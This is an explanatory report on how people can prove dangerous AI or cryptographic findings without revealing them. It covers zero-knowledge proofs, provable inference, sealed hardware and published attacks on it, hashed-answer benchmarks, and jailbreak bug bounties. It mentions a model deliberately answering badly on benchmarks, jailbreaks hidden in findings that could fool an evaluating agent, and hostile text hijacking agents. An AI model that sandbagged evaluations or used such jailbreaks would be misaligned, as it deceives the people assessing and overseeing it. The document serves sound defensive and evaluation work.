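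Any expert would have seen that the claim of zero gates was absurd. But Ryan could have chosen almost any number, and a forged claim of a believable 10% improvement might have caused a panic. Google's estimates did not depend on the bugs. Google fixed the code, and Babbush and colleagues issued a revised paper with new proofs on 15 April. The hashes of the circuits also changed, because the new program computed them differently. The team states that the circuits are the same, but outsiders cannot confirm this without seeing the circuits. A finder who expects to revise a proof should settle the file format before publishing the first commitment.

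Ryan suspects that the programmers left out some safety checks to save computing time, since a virtual machine has to prove every instruction. Finders will be tempted to do the same. Trail of Bits concludes that these proofs require trust in programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts. Ryan found the bugs only because Google had published its simulator with clear instructions. Before relying on proofs from a checking program, a payer should therefore insist that the program be public and offer a separate reward for breaking it.

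The proof has one more weakness, which the team noted. Its final layer relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer powerful enough to carry out the attack could also forge the proof.

### The reconstruction

On 1 June, 63 days after Google's paper appeared, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published a full design with working code. His paper, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), reports circuits that use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. In July, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) reduced the requirement to 835 qubits, but with about 24 times as many gates as Google's low-qubit circuit.

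Schrottenloher did not need to break the proof. Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement at Google, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that the most resource-intensive step in the attack is a multiplication. A few months earlier, the same team's paper on an unrelated quantum algorithm had included a new way to do that multiplication with less memory. Anyone who read both papers could combine them, and Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year. Schrottenloher credits the earlier paper for the main idea.

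Before deciding to withhold a method, a finder should review all of the team's publications, talks and public code, as well as the work of recent colleagues. If the central idea is already public, proving the finding directs readers to it.

### Gidney's case against the method

Gidney enjoyed the experiment but now thinks it was a mistake, for three reasons. First, announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem. Quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could multiply the number of people working on one question by a hundred, and the paper has already inspired a public contest to design better circuits. Second, knowing that a solution exists can make it much easier to find. Gidney recalls George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. Third, criminals and hostile governments can learn from a proof whom to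 threaten for the details. Gidney concludes that researchers "should just publish openly".

The objection about attention is well supported, since the contest exists. The other two are harder to judge from this case. Schrottenloher already worked on quantum attacks on elliptic curves and had the earlier paper to draw on, so a similar design might have appeared without the announcement. Nobody is known to have threatened the team, and Gidney thinks threats would be a serious danger mainly if machines able to run the attack already existed. That condition is met when a finder's attack works on today's computers. Such a finder could have an evaluator publish the proof anonymously, but would have to trust the evaluator with their identity.

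Defenders, meanwhile, got estimates they could use at once. Babbush and colleagues feared that people who overestimated the resources an attack would need would put off replacing their cryptography. Symbolic Software responded to the paper by advising all its clients to design new systems, from then on, to resist quantum computers. It gave this advice even though it called the evidence strong but not conclusive, and objected that the proof let other cryptographers check only a claim Google had chosen, not audit the work. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, argues that security teams could use the estimates with confidence only after Schrottenloher openly published circuits that could be tested.

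Gidney is probably right about quantum circuits that nobody can run yet and that build on a published idea, because publishing them does little harm and there is little benefit in keeping them secret. His argument is weaker for a finding that an attacker could use tomorrow, where even two months of secrecy would give defenders time to act. Trail of Bits adds that a proof cannot replace eventual disclosure, because defenders learn from the details.

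It is also unclear how much the proof added to Google's reputation. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and offered no public proof, yet the US government, which they had told before the announcement, was already urging a faster switch to newer standards. Large companies with access to officials can evidently do without a proof. An unknown finder has more to gain from one, since few people would take their word for it.

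### Which AI findings a program can check

A zero-knowledge virtual machine can help only if a program can decide whether the claim is true. This rules out many findings about AI.

| Finding | What a program could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploit | Whether it makes a copy of the software do something forbidden | Whether an AI model wrote it |
| Formal mathematical proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the theorem matters for real systems |
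| Score on a test with fixed answers | Whether the answers are correct | Whether the model gave them unaided |
| Universal jailbreak | Whether a classifier flags the replies | Whether the replies would really help an attacker |
| Help given to a novice in a laboratory | Whether the statistics follow from the recorded data | Whether the experiment took place as recorded |

The method is most promising for proving that an exploit works. The checking program contains a copy of the vulnerable software with a secret marker inside, and the finder supplies the exploit as private input. If the exploit retrieves the marker, the program reports success. Babbush and colleagues note that earlier researchers had proposed such proofs for ordinary software flaws, but had apparently demonstrated them only on flaws that were already public. The method suits a small library better than a web browser, because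 the machine has to prove every instruction and a browser can execute billions of them in a few seconds.

The checking program also has to identify the software, which tells attackers where to look. The finder could make the software part of the private input, but readers would then wonder whether it was a toy program with a planted flaw. A compromise is to publish a list of, say, 1,000 widely used programs and prove that the exploit works on one of them. Defenders would learn that a problem exists without knowing which program has it, so the finder would still have to tell the maintainers privately. Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced a similar difficulty in December, when they did not name the affected cryptography, because a checking program would have had to name it or include it in such a list.

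Formal proofs suit the method well because software already checks them. A finder could prove that a secret file contains a valid proof of a public theorem. But the theorem itself may be the most alarming part. If only the statement that a fast attack on a certain kind of lattice exists had been published, specialists would have learned nearly as much as they did from the rumours about Anthropic's lattice papers.

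Some attacks on cryptography can be proven without a virtual machine. The payer can create a fresh key pair for a signature scheme, give the finder only the public key, and ask for a signature on a message the payer chooses. If the finder succeeds, the attack works. The payer learns almost nothing about the method from the signature, because the payer could have made a valid one with the secret key. This test would have worked for the attack on HAWK-256, but not for the AES attack, which nobody can run.

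Jailbreaks are hard to prove this way because deciding whether an answer is dangerous takes judgment. A finder could use a classifier as the checking program, but the proof would then show only that the classifier had flagged a text, which could be alarming nonsense written to fool it. Laboratory findings are the hardest to prove this way. If a model helps novices grow a virus, for example, the evidence lies in the lab work they did over several weeks. A program can check the study's calculations but not whether the finder invented the data. These findings need an evaluator who can question the people involved and inspect their records.

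### Proving that a model produced an output

A working exploit doesn't by itself prove that an AI model has a capability, because a skilled person could have written it. The finder also has to show that the model produced it. Proofs of this kind took far fewer resources in 2026 than before.

The developer or an auditor first commits to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The party running the model then proves that those weights produce a particular reply to a particular prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that would let customers confirm that a provider had not secretly swapped in a different model. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a rival system. The figures below come from different hardware and models, so they show the scale of the overhead but cannot be used to rank the systems.

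| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Cost compared with running the model | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
| Speed on one graphics processor | About 111 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply |
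| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Pogorelec (2026) gives FlashProve's overhead in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Solberg reports its other figures. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with only seven billion parameters.

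At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, short findings are cheap to prove. Proving 22 attempts at an unreliable method would cost about $1.41. Long tasks would cost far more. Finding the HAWK attack took about $100,000 of computing, and a full proof at 41 to 50 times that cost would come to between $4 million and $5 million, even if the overhead were no worse for a larger model. Existing systems also prove only single runs of a model. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that these systems leave out the external tools that an AI agent calls between runs. This is a serious limitation because many of the most worrying findings concern agents.

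The proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the one people normally use. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and their results can vary between machines, so both systems replace these models with versions that use exact whole-number arithmetic. On one standard set of texts, Sable's version had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If the differences fell at random, only about 5% of 20-token replies would match throughout. A jailbreak that works on a company's ordinary service might therefore fail on the version used for proofs, unless the company serves that version to everyone.

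A more basic problem is that making the proof requires the model's weights. A finder can make one alone for a model that anyone can download, but for a closed model needs help from the developer, who is most likely to dispute the finding. Both systems also serve readers who already have the prompt and the reply, whereas a finder wants to hide them.

An arrangement that needs less computation might serve finders better. A developer could attach a digital signature to every reply, covering the prompt, the reply, the model version and the date. The developer would have no reason to sign a false reply that counts against its own model. A finder could then feed the signed record into a virtual machine as a private input and prove both that the developer had signed it and that the reply contained a working exploit. The amount of computation would depend on the checking program, not on the size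 of the model.

Neither a signature nor a proof shows that the model did the difficult part. A dishonest finder could paste a finished exploit into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, and the reply would still be the model's genuine output. The checking program could reject replies that copy the prompt word for word, but the finder could disguise the exploit with a simple cipher and ask the model to decode it. An evaluator who reads the prompt would usually spot the trick at once. So even when a program can confirm that the model produced a dangerous output, someone may still have to read the prompt before a payer can conclude that the model has the ability.

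## Checking a finding inside sealed computers or with harmless substitutes

A human evaluator who reads the prompt behind a finding cannot unlearn the method. Software could read the prompt instead, on a computer that hides its memory from its owner and wipes it afterwards. Another approach is to avoid the hazardous details by testing the model on a harmless task or publishing questions with hashed answers.

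### How a sealed computer proves what it is running

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a trusted execution environment as a small, encrypted computer inside an ordinary one. The processor encrypts the memory this sealed computer uses, so the operator of the machine should see only scrambled data. The finder also needs evidence that the right program is running inside. Remote attestation supplies it:

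1. The finder and the payer agree on a checking program and compute its hash.
2. The sealed computer starts, and the chip hashes the firmware and the program it has loaded.
3. The program creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs the hashes and the new public key with a secret key that is designed never to leave the hardware.
4. The finder checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with the expected ones.
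5. If everything matches, the finder encrypts the files so that only the program inside can open them.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it's any good, so both sides still have to inspect it. They also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require, but they can run almost any software at a tolerable speed.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype for an auditor with secret tests and a developer with secret model weights. On Amazon's servers, it gave a small Llama model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It was designed to release only an overall score, with a signed statement tying the score to hashes of the model and the tests. Running the model this way cost about 48 times as much as on an ordinary graphics processor ($5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12), mostly because the sealed computer had no graphics processor.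 Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with one to cost about five times as much as ordinary use, which would be far less than cryptographic proofs of model outputs cost.

With this arrangement, a developer can load a closed model without showing anyone the weights, and a finder can load a method without showing it to the developer. But the developer has to cooperate by loading the model. If the checking program instead sends its prompts to the developer's public service, the developer can read them in its logs.

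### The NDAI mechanism

Stephenson and colleagues use sealed computers to solve the disclosure game, in which a seller hides a valuable secret because the buyer could take it without paying. Their mechanism works as follows:

1. The seller and the buyer each decide whether to send an AI agent into the sealed computer. If either refuses, they are back in the original game.
2. The buyer gives its agent a budget. The seller gives its agent the secret, or as much of it as the hardware can safely protect.
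3. The seller's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent, which inspects it and judges its worth.
4. The agents bargain over a price, and each then chooses to accept or exit.
5. If both accept, the computer releases the secret to the buyer and the money to the seller. If either exits or time runs out, it deletes the session.

The agents split equally the value that the sale adds to what the seller could make alone. In the earlier example, the secret was worth 0.8 and the seller could make 0.4 from it alone. The sale adds 0.4, so the seller receives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the buyer gains 0.2. In general, the price is (1 + *a*)/2 times the secret's worth, where *a* is the fraction of that worth the seller could make alone.

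Stephenson and colleagues prefer inspection to a proof of selected properties because a buyer may not know which properties to ask about. In their example, a buyer who wants a forklift gets proof that the product lifts 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, but the product is an elephant. An agent that can read a whole finding might notice that the finder had pasted a disguised exploit into the prompt, even if nobody had told it to look for one.

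The agents will make mistakes, but the buyer's budget limits overpayment and the seller's agent rejects offers that are too low. Stephenson and colleagues argue that these safeguards preserve most of the benefit when errors are moderate. But in their worked example, the buyer's agent is as likely to offer too little as too much, so half of the sales fail.

### The security limit

Sealed computers can be broken, so Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several providers. The attack they model is collusion, in which just enough providers combine their shares to steal it. Stealing doesn't pay if the secret is worth no more than

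Φ = *kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

where:

- *k* is the number of providers whose shares are needed to rebuild the secret;
- *p* is the chance of detecting any one provider's breach;
- *C* is the penalty for each colluding provider if the group is caught;
- Φ is the highest value the arrangement can protect.

The chance that nobody notices is (1 − *p*)^*k*. If nobody notices, each colluder gets an equal share of the secret's value, *v*/*k*. If someone does, each pays *C*. Collusion is therefore unprofitable when (1 − *p*)^*k* × *v*/*k* is at most (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) × *C*, and solving for *v* gives the formula. With three providers, a 30% chance of detecting each and a $1 million penalty, the group goes undetected 34.3% of the time. The limit on the secret's value is then 3 × $1 million × 0.657/0.343, or about $5.7 million.

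The derivation in the paper's main text is inconsistent. It gives the group's chance of being caught as *p*^*k*, but its result contains (1 − *p*)^*k*. Read literally, *p*^*k* is the chance of detecting every breach, so larger conspiracies would be less likely to be caught and the limit in the example would fall to about $83,000. The published formula follows if detecting any one breach exposes the group, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The appendix uses this reading for breaches detected independently.

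The limit is very sensitive to the chance of detection, as the table shows for a $1 million penalty.

| Providers needed | 0.5% chance each | 5% chance each | 30% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $53,000 | $430,000 |
| 3 | $45,000 | $500,000 | $5.7 million |
| 5 | $127,000 | $1.5 million | $24.7 million |

Stephenson and colleagues assume a detection chance of only 0.5% but a penalty of $7.5 billion, reasoning that a provider caught stealing would lose all its future profits from sealed computing. They also assume that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to notice, which gives a limit of about $1.03 billion with three colluders. Without that assumption, the limit falls to about $340 million. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and nobody knows the real chance of detection.

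The formula also doesn't cover outsiders who break into the hardware, since they never agreed to pay *C*. If several providers use the same make of chip, one technique may work against all of them, so counting the providers as separate obstacles overstates the protection.

### Changes for dangerous findings

In the original mechanism, the buyer receives the secret when a sale succeeds. For a dangerous finding, the computer should release only a verdict and a payment, and delete the details whatever the outcome. A developer that needs the method for a repair can get it through a separate channel.

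The finder must also ensure that the payer's agent cannot leak the method in its answer. If the agent must choose from four verdicts and five payment levels, it has only 20 possible answers, so its choice can carry about 4.3 bits of information. A written explanation could contain the whole method. An exact price can also reveal too much, and a broad payment band reveals less. In the example above, a payer who knows the bargaining rule can divide the price of 0.6 by 0.75 to recover the secret's worth.

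A harder problem is that the agent has to read the finding to catch cheating, and a jailbreak in the finding could make the agent report a false verdict. Requiring several different models to agree would help, but perhaps not against a jailbreak that works on all of them.

The penalty in the formula does not reflect harm to the public either. Suppose an attacker would pay $3 million for a method that could do $1 billion of damage to hospitals. Under the formula, three providers facing $1 million penalties each could safely hold it, because selling it would lose them money. But they would have little reason to spend more than $3 million, their combined penalties, on keeping thieves out. For the expected penalty to match the damage, each would have to face a penalty of about $507 million. Few providers would accept that, and a hostile government might ignore market prices. Whether a finding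 may enter a rented sealed computer at all should therefore depend on its hazard grade, and a method that could cause mass casualties probably should not enter one.

### Do AI agents recognise a sealed computer?

The NDAI mechanism works only if the seller's agent discloses freely when it is protected and holds back when it isn't. An AI model cannot detect what hardware it is running on, so it has to rely on what it is told. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten models respond to evidence about their hardware.

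Each model acted as an inventor's agent and answered a buyer who asked for full technical details. The researchers used ten inventions and four descriptions of the environment, and ran every combination five times, for 2,000 runs in all. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 (disclosed nothing) to 1 (disclosed everything). The table gives the average scores for all the models and for three of them.

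| What the agent learned | All ten models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It had no protection | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| It was in a sealed computer | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| The same, and an attestation check passed | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| The same, but the check failed | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than after an unsupported claim of security. After a successful check, seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models reliably notice danger but cannot reliably verify safety. They consider verifying safety the more important ability, since a seller's agent that stays silent in a safe place loses the sale.

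For dangerous findings, the first row is more worrying. Even when told plainly that outsiders might keep or leak their messages, the models gave away about 30% of the details on average, and GPT-5.2 gave away 59%. Someone who has found a dangerous method could not accept that much disclosure, though an inventor might accept it to attract a buyer.

Bottazzi and Park's experiment used no real sealed computer, and they invented the attestation results. They also assumed that a model discloses more because it feels safer, although it may simply be more talkative. Newer models may behave differently. A finder can also use an ordinary program instead of an AI agent to check the attestation and block the transfer of the file if anything fails to match.

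### Attacks on the hardware

That check is only as reliable as the chip that signs the attestation, and researchers repeatedly broke such chips in 2025 and 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, in an attack called TEE.fail. The stolen keys also undermined attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand attackers with physical access.

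*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), published in September, describes an attack that needs about $159 of parts, control of the server's software and one brief visit to the machine. On Intel systems, the attack can expose protected data and forge an attestation. The researchers list data-centre staff, someone in the supply chain, and officials with legal powers to compel access as people who might get such a visit. The last group matters to a finder who fears that a government will keep the method for itself.

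Other attacks don't require physical access to the machine. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one on AMD's servers. Tom's Hardware reports that it lets a malicious host read and alter protected memory and forge attestations, and that it succeeds every time. *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack, published in September, with similar results. Manufacturers can patch some of these flaws, and a finder can reject a machine whose attestation shows old firmware, although a forged attestation can defeat that precaution.

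A genuine attestation can also mislead. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, summarised in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), found that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine after the user had checked a legitimate one. The protocol checks which software is running, but not on which machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

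Researchers developed all of these attacks, which do not show that criminals are stealing secrets this way. Most also require a host who is malicious or has lost control of the server. A sealed computer therefore makes most sense in a trusted evaluator's locked room. The evaluator's staff do not need to read the method, and a thief has to get past both the staff and the chip's protections.

### Proving a flaw on the finder's own computer

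The idea of selling dangerous knowledge through sealed hardware is older than NDAI. In *Sealed-Glass Proofs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed using such hardware to sell software flaws. They assumed that it could reliably attest to a program but could keep nothing secret from the machine it ran on, like a sealed box made of glass. The finder runs the checking program on their own computer, so any leak only shows them a flaw they already know. The buyer receives a signed statement that the exploit works, and a contract enforced by software can exchange the exploit for payment.

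This removes the risk of a dishonest host but gives the finder physical control of the machine that signs the verdict. A dishonest finder could use an attack like those above to forge it. Running the check on the finder's own hardware therefore keeps the secret safer but makes the verdict weaker than running it on someone else's. For a finding worth a few thousand dollars, forging an attestation may take more effort than the reward justifies. For a very large reward, the payer should insist on a machine that the finder has never touched.

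### Harmless tasks that need the same skill

Some claims can be tested without dangerous material. A finder can show that a model can find and exploit software flaws by testing it on a program that nobody uses, in which the evaluator has planted a flaw. The finder can show that the model can guide a novice through difficult laboratory work by choosing a procedure that requires similar techniques but uses a harmless organism. The attack on the small version of HAWK also used a harmless substitute, since the target protected nothing.

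A harmless substitute task can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Such tasks are often common in textbooks, so the model may have seen many worked examples of them but would fail on an unpublished step in the dangerous version. The developer's safeguards also aren't meant to block harmless requests, so a success may show that the model has the relevant knowledge but not that an ordinary user could get it.

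A harmless substitute can also make a model look safer than it is. A planted flaw may be harder to find than the flaws in real software. A model trained to avoid biology may perform badly on innocent laboratory questions, even though an attacker could restore the skill with further training. A substitute also understates the danger if the finder's elicitation method depends on details of the dangerous task that the substitute lacks.

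Suppose finders claim that 100 models have a dangerous ability, and ten of them do. Nine of those ten pass a substitute task, but so do 18 of the 90 models without the ability. Only nine of the 27 models that pass are therefore dangerous, compared with one of the 73 that fail. In this invented case, the task is good for dismissing claims but poor for proving them. To learn the real rates for a substitute, a trusted group would have to test several models on both the harmless and the dangerous task. It could then publish how well the harmless task predicts results on the dangerous one, while keeping the dangerous task secret.

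Safeguard failures need a different substitute, because demonstrating a jailbreak normally means getting the model to produce something forbidden. A developer could add a harmless topic, such as the rules of an invented card game, to the list of subjects its safeguards block. A finder could then demonstrate the jailbreak by getting the model to explain the rules, without obtaining a dangerous answer. But the developer may guard the card game less carefully than it guards information about weapons, and the technique itself remains hazardous.

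### Benchmarks with hashed answers

A conventional benchmark about weapons would be a published list of questions with correct answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions with only hashes of the answers. Experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor sends each question to the other experts, who answer it if they can and return only hashes, so the auditor never sees the answers. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes agree. Anyone can then put the questions to a model, hash its replies and count the matches.

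The question serves as the salt, which stops an attacker from using one precomputed table of hashes for all questions. But the question is public, so the attacker can still guess answers, and a yes-or-no answer takes at most two guesses. Bricman therefore recommends obscure answers and a slow hash function, set to take about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary computer. Trying 10,000 chemical names would then take about a week on one core, but ten minutes on 1,000 rented cores.

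An attacker with an AI model can find the answer faster by trying the model's most likely answers first. If the right answer is among the model's first 100 guesses, one processor core finds it in under two hours. Old hashes become easier to crack as public models improve, and nobody can withdraw a benchmark that people have already copied.

The scores can also mislead. A correct answer in slightly different words produces a different hash and counts as wrong, so a score may understate a model's knowledge. But short factual answers test recall, and a model that can name a substance may be unable to help anyone make it. Developers can also report a false score, and a model may deliberately answer badly. Running the benchmark in a sealed computer would address false reports but not deliberate underperformance.

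The questions themselves point to dangerous subjects. Bricman suggests mixing in less sensitive ones to waste attackers' time, but this distorts the result. If only ten of 100 questions matter, a model could score 90% while missing all ten, or score 10% by answering only those ten correctly. He also suggests releasing questions in stages, with correct answers to one stage unlocking the next. This would hide the later questions from people who know little, but it would also draw more attention to the first ones.

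### What each method leaks

| Method | What others learn when it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed computer run by someone else | The verdict and payment | A breach exposes the method, and possibly the model's weights |
| Sealed hardware owned by the finder | The verdict and the checking program | The payer accepts a forged verdict |
| Harmless substitute | The skill tested and usually the task | The solution reveals a technique that also works on dangerous tasks |
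| Hashed-answer benchmark | Every published question and the model's score | Attackers recover answers by guessing |

A sealed computer also leaks information to its host even if nobody breaks the encryption. The host can see when the check started and how long it ran, and a run of several days suggests a long task by an AI agent. AMD's *TDXRay*, a bulletin on research that traced how sealed machines use their memory, describes such observations as already known and outside what its product is designed to prevent. The checking program can hide some of this by always running for the same length of time, but then even simple checks take as long as the longest one.

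Publishing a harmless substitute task helps evaluators, but it also lets anyone train a model on the task. This risk grows as the task is used more, and the more closely the task matches the dangerous skill, the more of that skill the training teaches. An evaluator can keep the best tasks private and replace them when they become known, but finders then cannot practise on them before making a claim.

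## Setting and paying the reward

Once a payer has a reliable verdict, it owes the finder a reward. The terms of the reward affect what people look for, how carefully they work and whether they keep quiet afterwards. Several AI companies already publish such terms, mostly for finding ways around their own safeguards.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI pays people who find universal jailbreaks that make its models answer dangerous questions about biology. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required testers to find one prompt that got the model to answer five questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The first person to clear all five would receive $25,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller amounts for partial successes. OpenAI invited testers it already trusted, and it vetted applications from others. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, model output, finding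 and message.

An earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), had somewhat different terms. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the main reward.

| | September 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app | GPT-5.5 until 27 July, and GPT-5.6 |
| Questions | Ten | Five | A set challenge of unstated length |
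| Universal jailbreak | $25,000, first only | $25,000, first only | $50,000 |
| Several prompts that together answer everything | $10,000, first team only | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion |

Under the published terms, only GPT-5.6 has been in scope since 27 July. OpenAI promised to tell its researchers about later changes, so outsiders may not know the current scope. It is also unclear from the July announcement whether the $50,000 still goes only to the first finder. OpenAI did not report in any of the three announcements how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won. The increase could mean that nobody had succeeded, that too few good testers had applied, or that OpenAI thought the newer model was more dangerous.

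The bounty is fairly safe to run because OpenAI chose a fixed set of questions, so a tester gains nothing by asking the model for something worse. Requiring a single prompt is harder to defend, because an attacker who needs five prompts to get five answers is about as dangerous as one who needs only one. In 2025 OpenAI also offered $10,000 for getting the answers with several prompts, and it should have kept that prize.

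### What other programmes pay for

Anthropic's similar programme offered up to $15,000 in 2024 (Anthropic, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*) and up to $25,000 in 2025 (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the maximum was $35,000 by 2026.

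OpenAI pays more for ordinary software flaws. In November 2026 it raised the usual maximum for a critical flaw in its main products to $30,000, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. An exceptional flaw can earn $100,000 before bonuses, up from $20,000 before March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025). Quinn reports for the news site DIGIT that the company also runs a public bounty of up to $7,500 for safety problems, mainly in AI agents.

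| Programme | What earns the top reward | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 | Vetted applicants |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | A new universal jailbreak on set biology questions | $35,000 | Vetted applicants |
| OpenAI, safety | A serious flaw in an AI agent | $7,500 | The public |
| OpenAI, security | An exceptional flaw in its software | About $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers |

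None of these companies offers a reward simply for showing that a model has a dangerous ability. When OpenAI (2026) launched its safety bounty in March, it excluded jailbreaks and said it would consider unlisted problems case by case if they came with discrete steps for fixing them. A dangerous ability usually has no such fix, so someone who finds one has no published reward to refer to.

Rethink Priorities proposed a programme to fill this gap. An independent organisation or a government would set thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance, then pay members of the public up to $1 million for showing that a model had crossed one. An outside payer has no product to protect, so it has one less reason to reject valid claims. But it can't fix the model, so it would still need an arrangement with the developer.

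To qualify for the safety bounty, an attack that uses hostile text to hijack a user's agent must also work at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls this far too strict, since a single success can do great harm. But the rule saves reviewers from investigating flukes. A payer could accept lower success rates and still keep that benefit if the finder states the rate and pays part of the extra checking cost out of the reward.

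### Who can take part

Vetting keeps dangerous material away from strangers, but it also excludes people with no track record. An open programme accepts reports from anyone, so it attracts more poor ones, and AI has made this worse because anyone can now generate a plausible report in minutes. GitHub, which hosts software projects, restructured its bug bounty in July 2026 to reduce low-effort and AI-generated reports. The table combines the new reward amounts from GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) with the old ones from TechRadar's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026).

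| Severity | Everyone, before | Public programme, after | Invited researchers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $500–$1,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000–$5,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000–$20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000–$30,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher earns an invitation with one critical finding, two of high severity, four of medium severity or seven of low severity. Those without a track record can make up to four submissions while they build one. GitHub had already asked for a working demonstration with each report, and told researchers in *Raising the bar* that one validated finding was worth more than ten speculative ones.

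These rules should reduce the reviewers' workload, but an outsider with a single serious discovery now earns a third of what an insider would. For dangerous findings, a payer could limit the number of reports without lowering the reward. It could also ask for the finder's comparison with an older model before assigning a reviewer, because an AI system can write a convincing description of a capability much more easily than it can supply a reproducible test result.

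Money alone does not produce useful reports. In 2022 OpenAI ran a contest for feedback on problems with ChatGPT, received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credit. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that the company's researchers learned nothing valuable from the entries, mainly because the contest was poorly designed. That researcher would have required entrants to submit several examples of one problem.

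### How much to pay

A reward has to be large enough to cover failed attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose an attempt takes 100 hours of a specialist's time, worth $100 an hour, for a total of $10,000. A $50,000 prize covers that cost on average only if the specialist has at least a 20% chance of winning. With a 5% chance, the prize would have to be $200,000.

The real chances may be much lower. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that in the first test of Anthropic's new safeguards, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak. In a public test in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past eight questions. Four succeeded and shared $55,000, or about $15 for each hour the whole group spent. People evidently take part for other reasons too, such as curiosity and reputation. A strict non-disclosure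 agreement greatly limits the reputation they can gain, so a payer who requires one should expect to pay more.

One alternative is to pay for time. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute offered a bounty for new tests of dangerous abilities, and expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for each successful test. Paying by the hour suits planned work better than unexpected discoveries, because nobody can say afterwards how many hours of using a model led to an accidental finding.

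Payers also have to decide between fixed prices and ranges. GitHub chose fixed prices because ranges had left researchers uncertain and taken up staff time. OpenAI kept ranges for software flaws, with a multiplier for high-quality reports and larger bonuses for regular contributors. A fixed price for each hazard grade is probably better for dangerous findings, because it leaves the finder and the payer less to argue about while both hold hazardous material. The reward should not rise with the amount of harmful output the finder produces.

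Price changes need a transition rule, because a finder who expects an increase has a reason to delay reporting a hazard. When OpenAI raised its security rewards, it applied the new ranges to every report it had not yet paid for and paid the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. When GitHub cut its public prices, it kept the old ones for reports already in the queue.

### First finders and duplicates

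If only the first finder gets paid, people rush to submit half-tested claims and skip the comparison with older models, and anyone who suspects a rival is ahead may give up. The rule persists because it caps the payer's costs and prevents a simple fraud, in which a finder passes the method to a friend and both claim the full reward.

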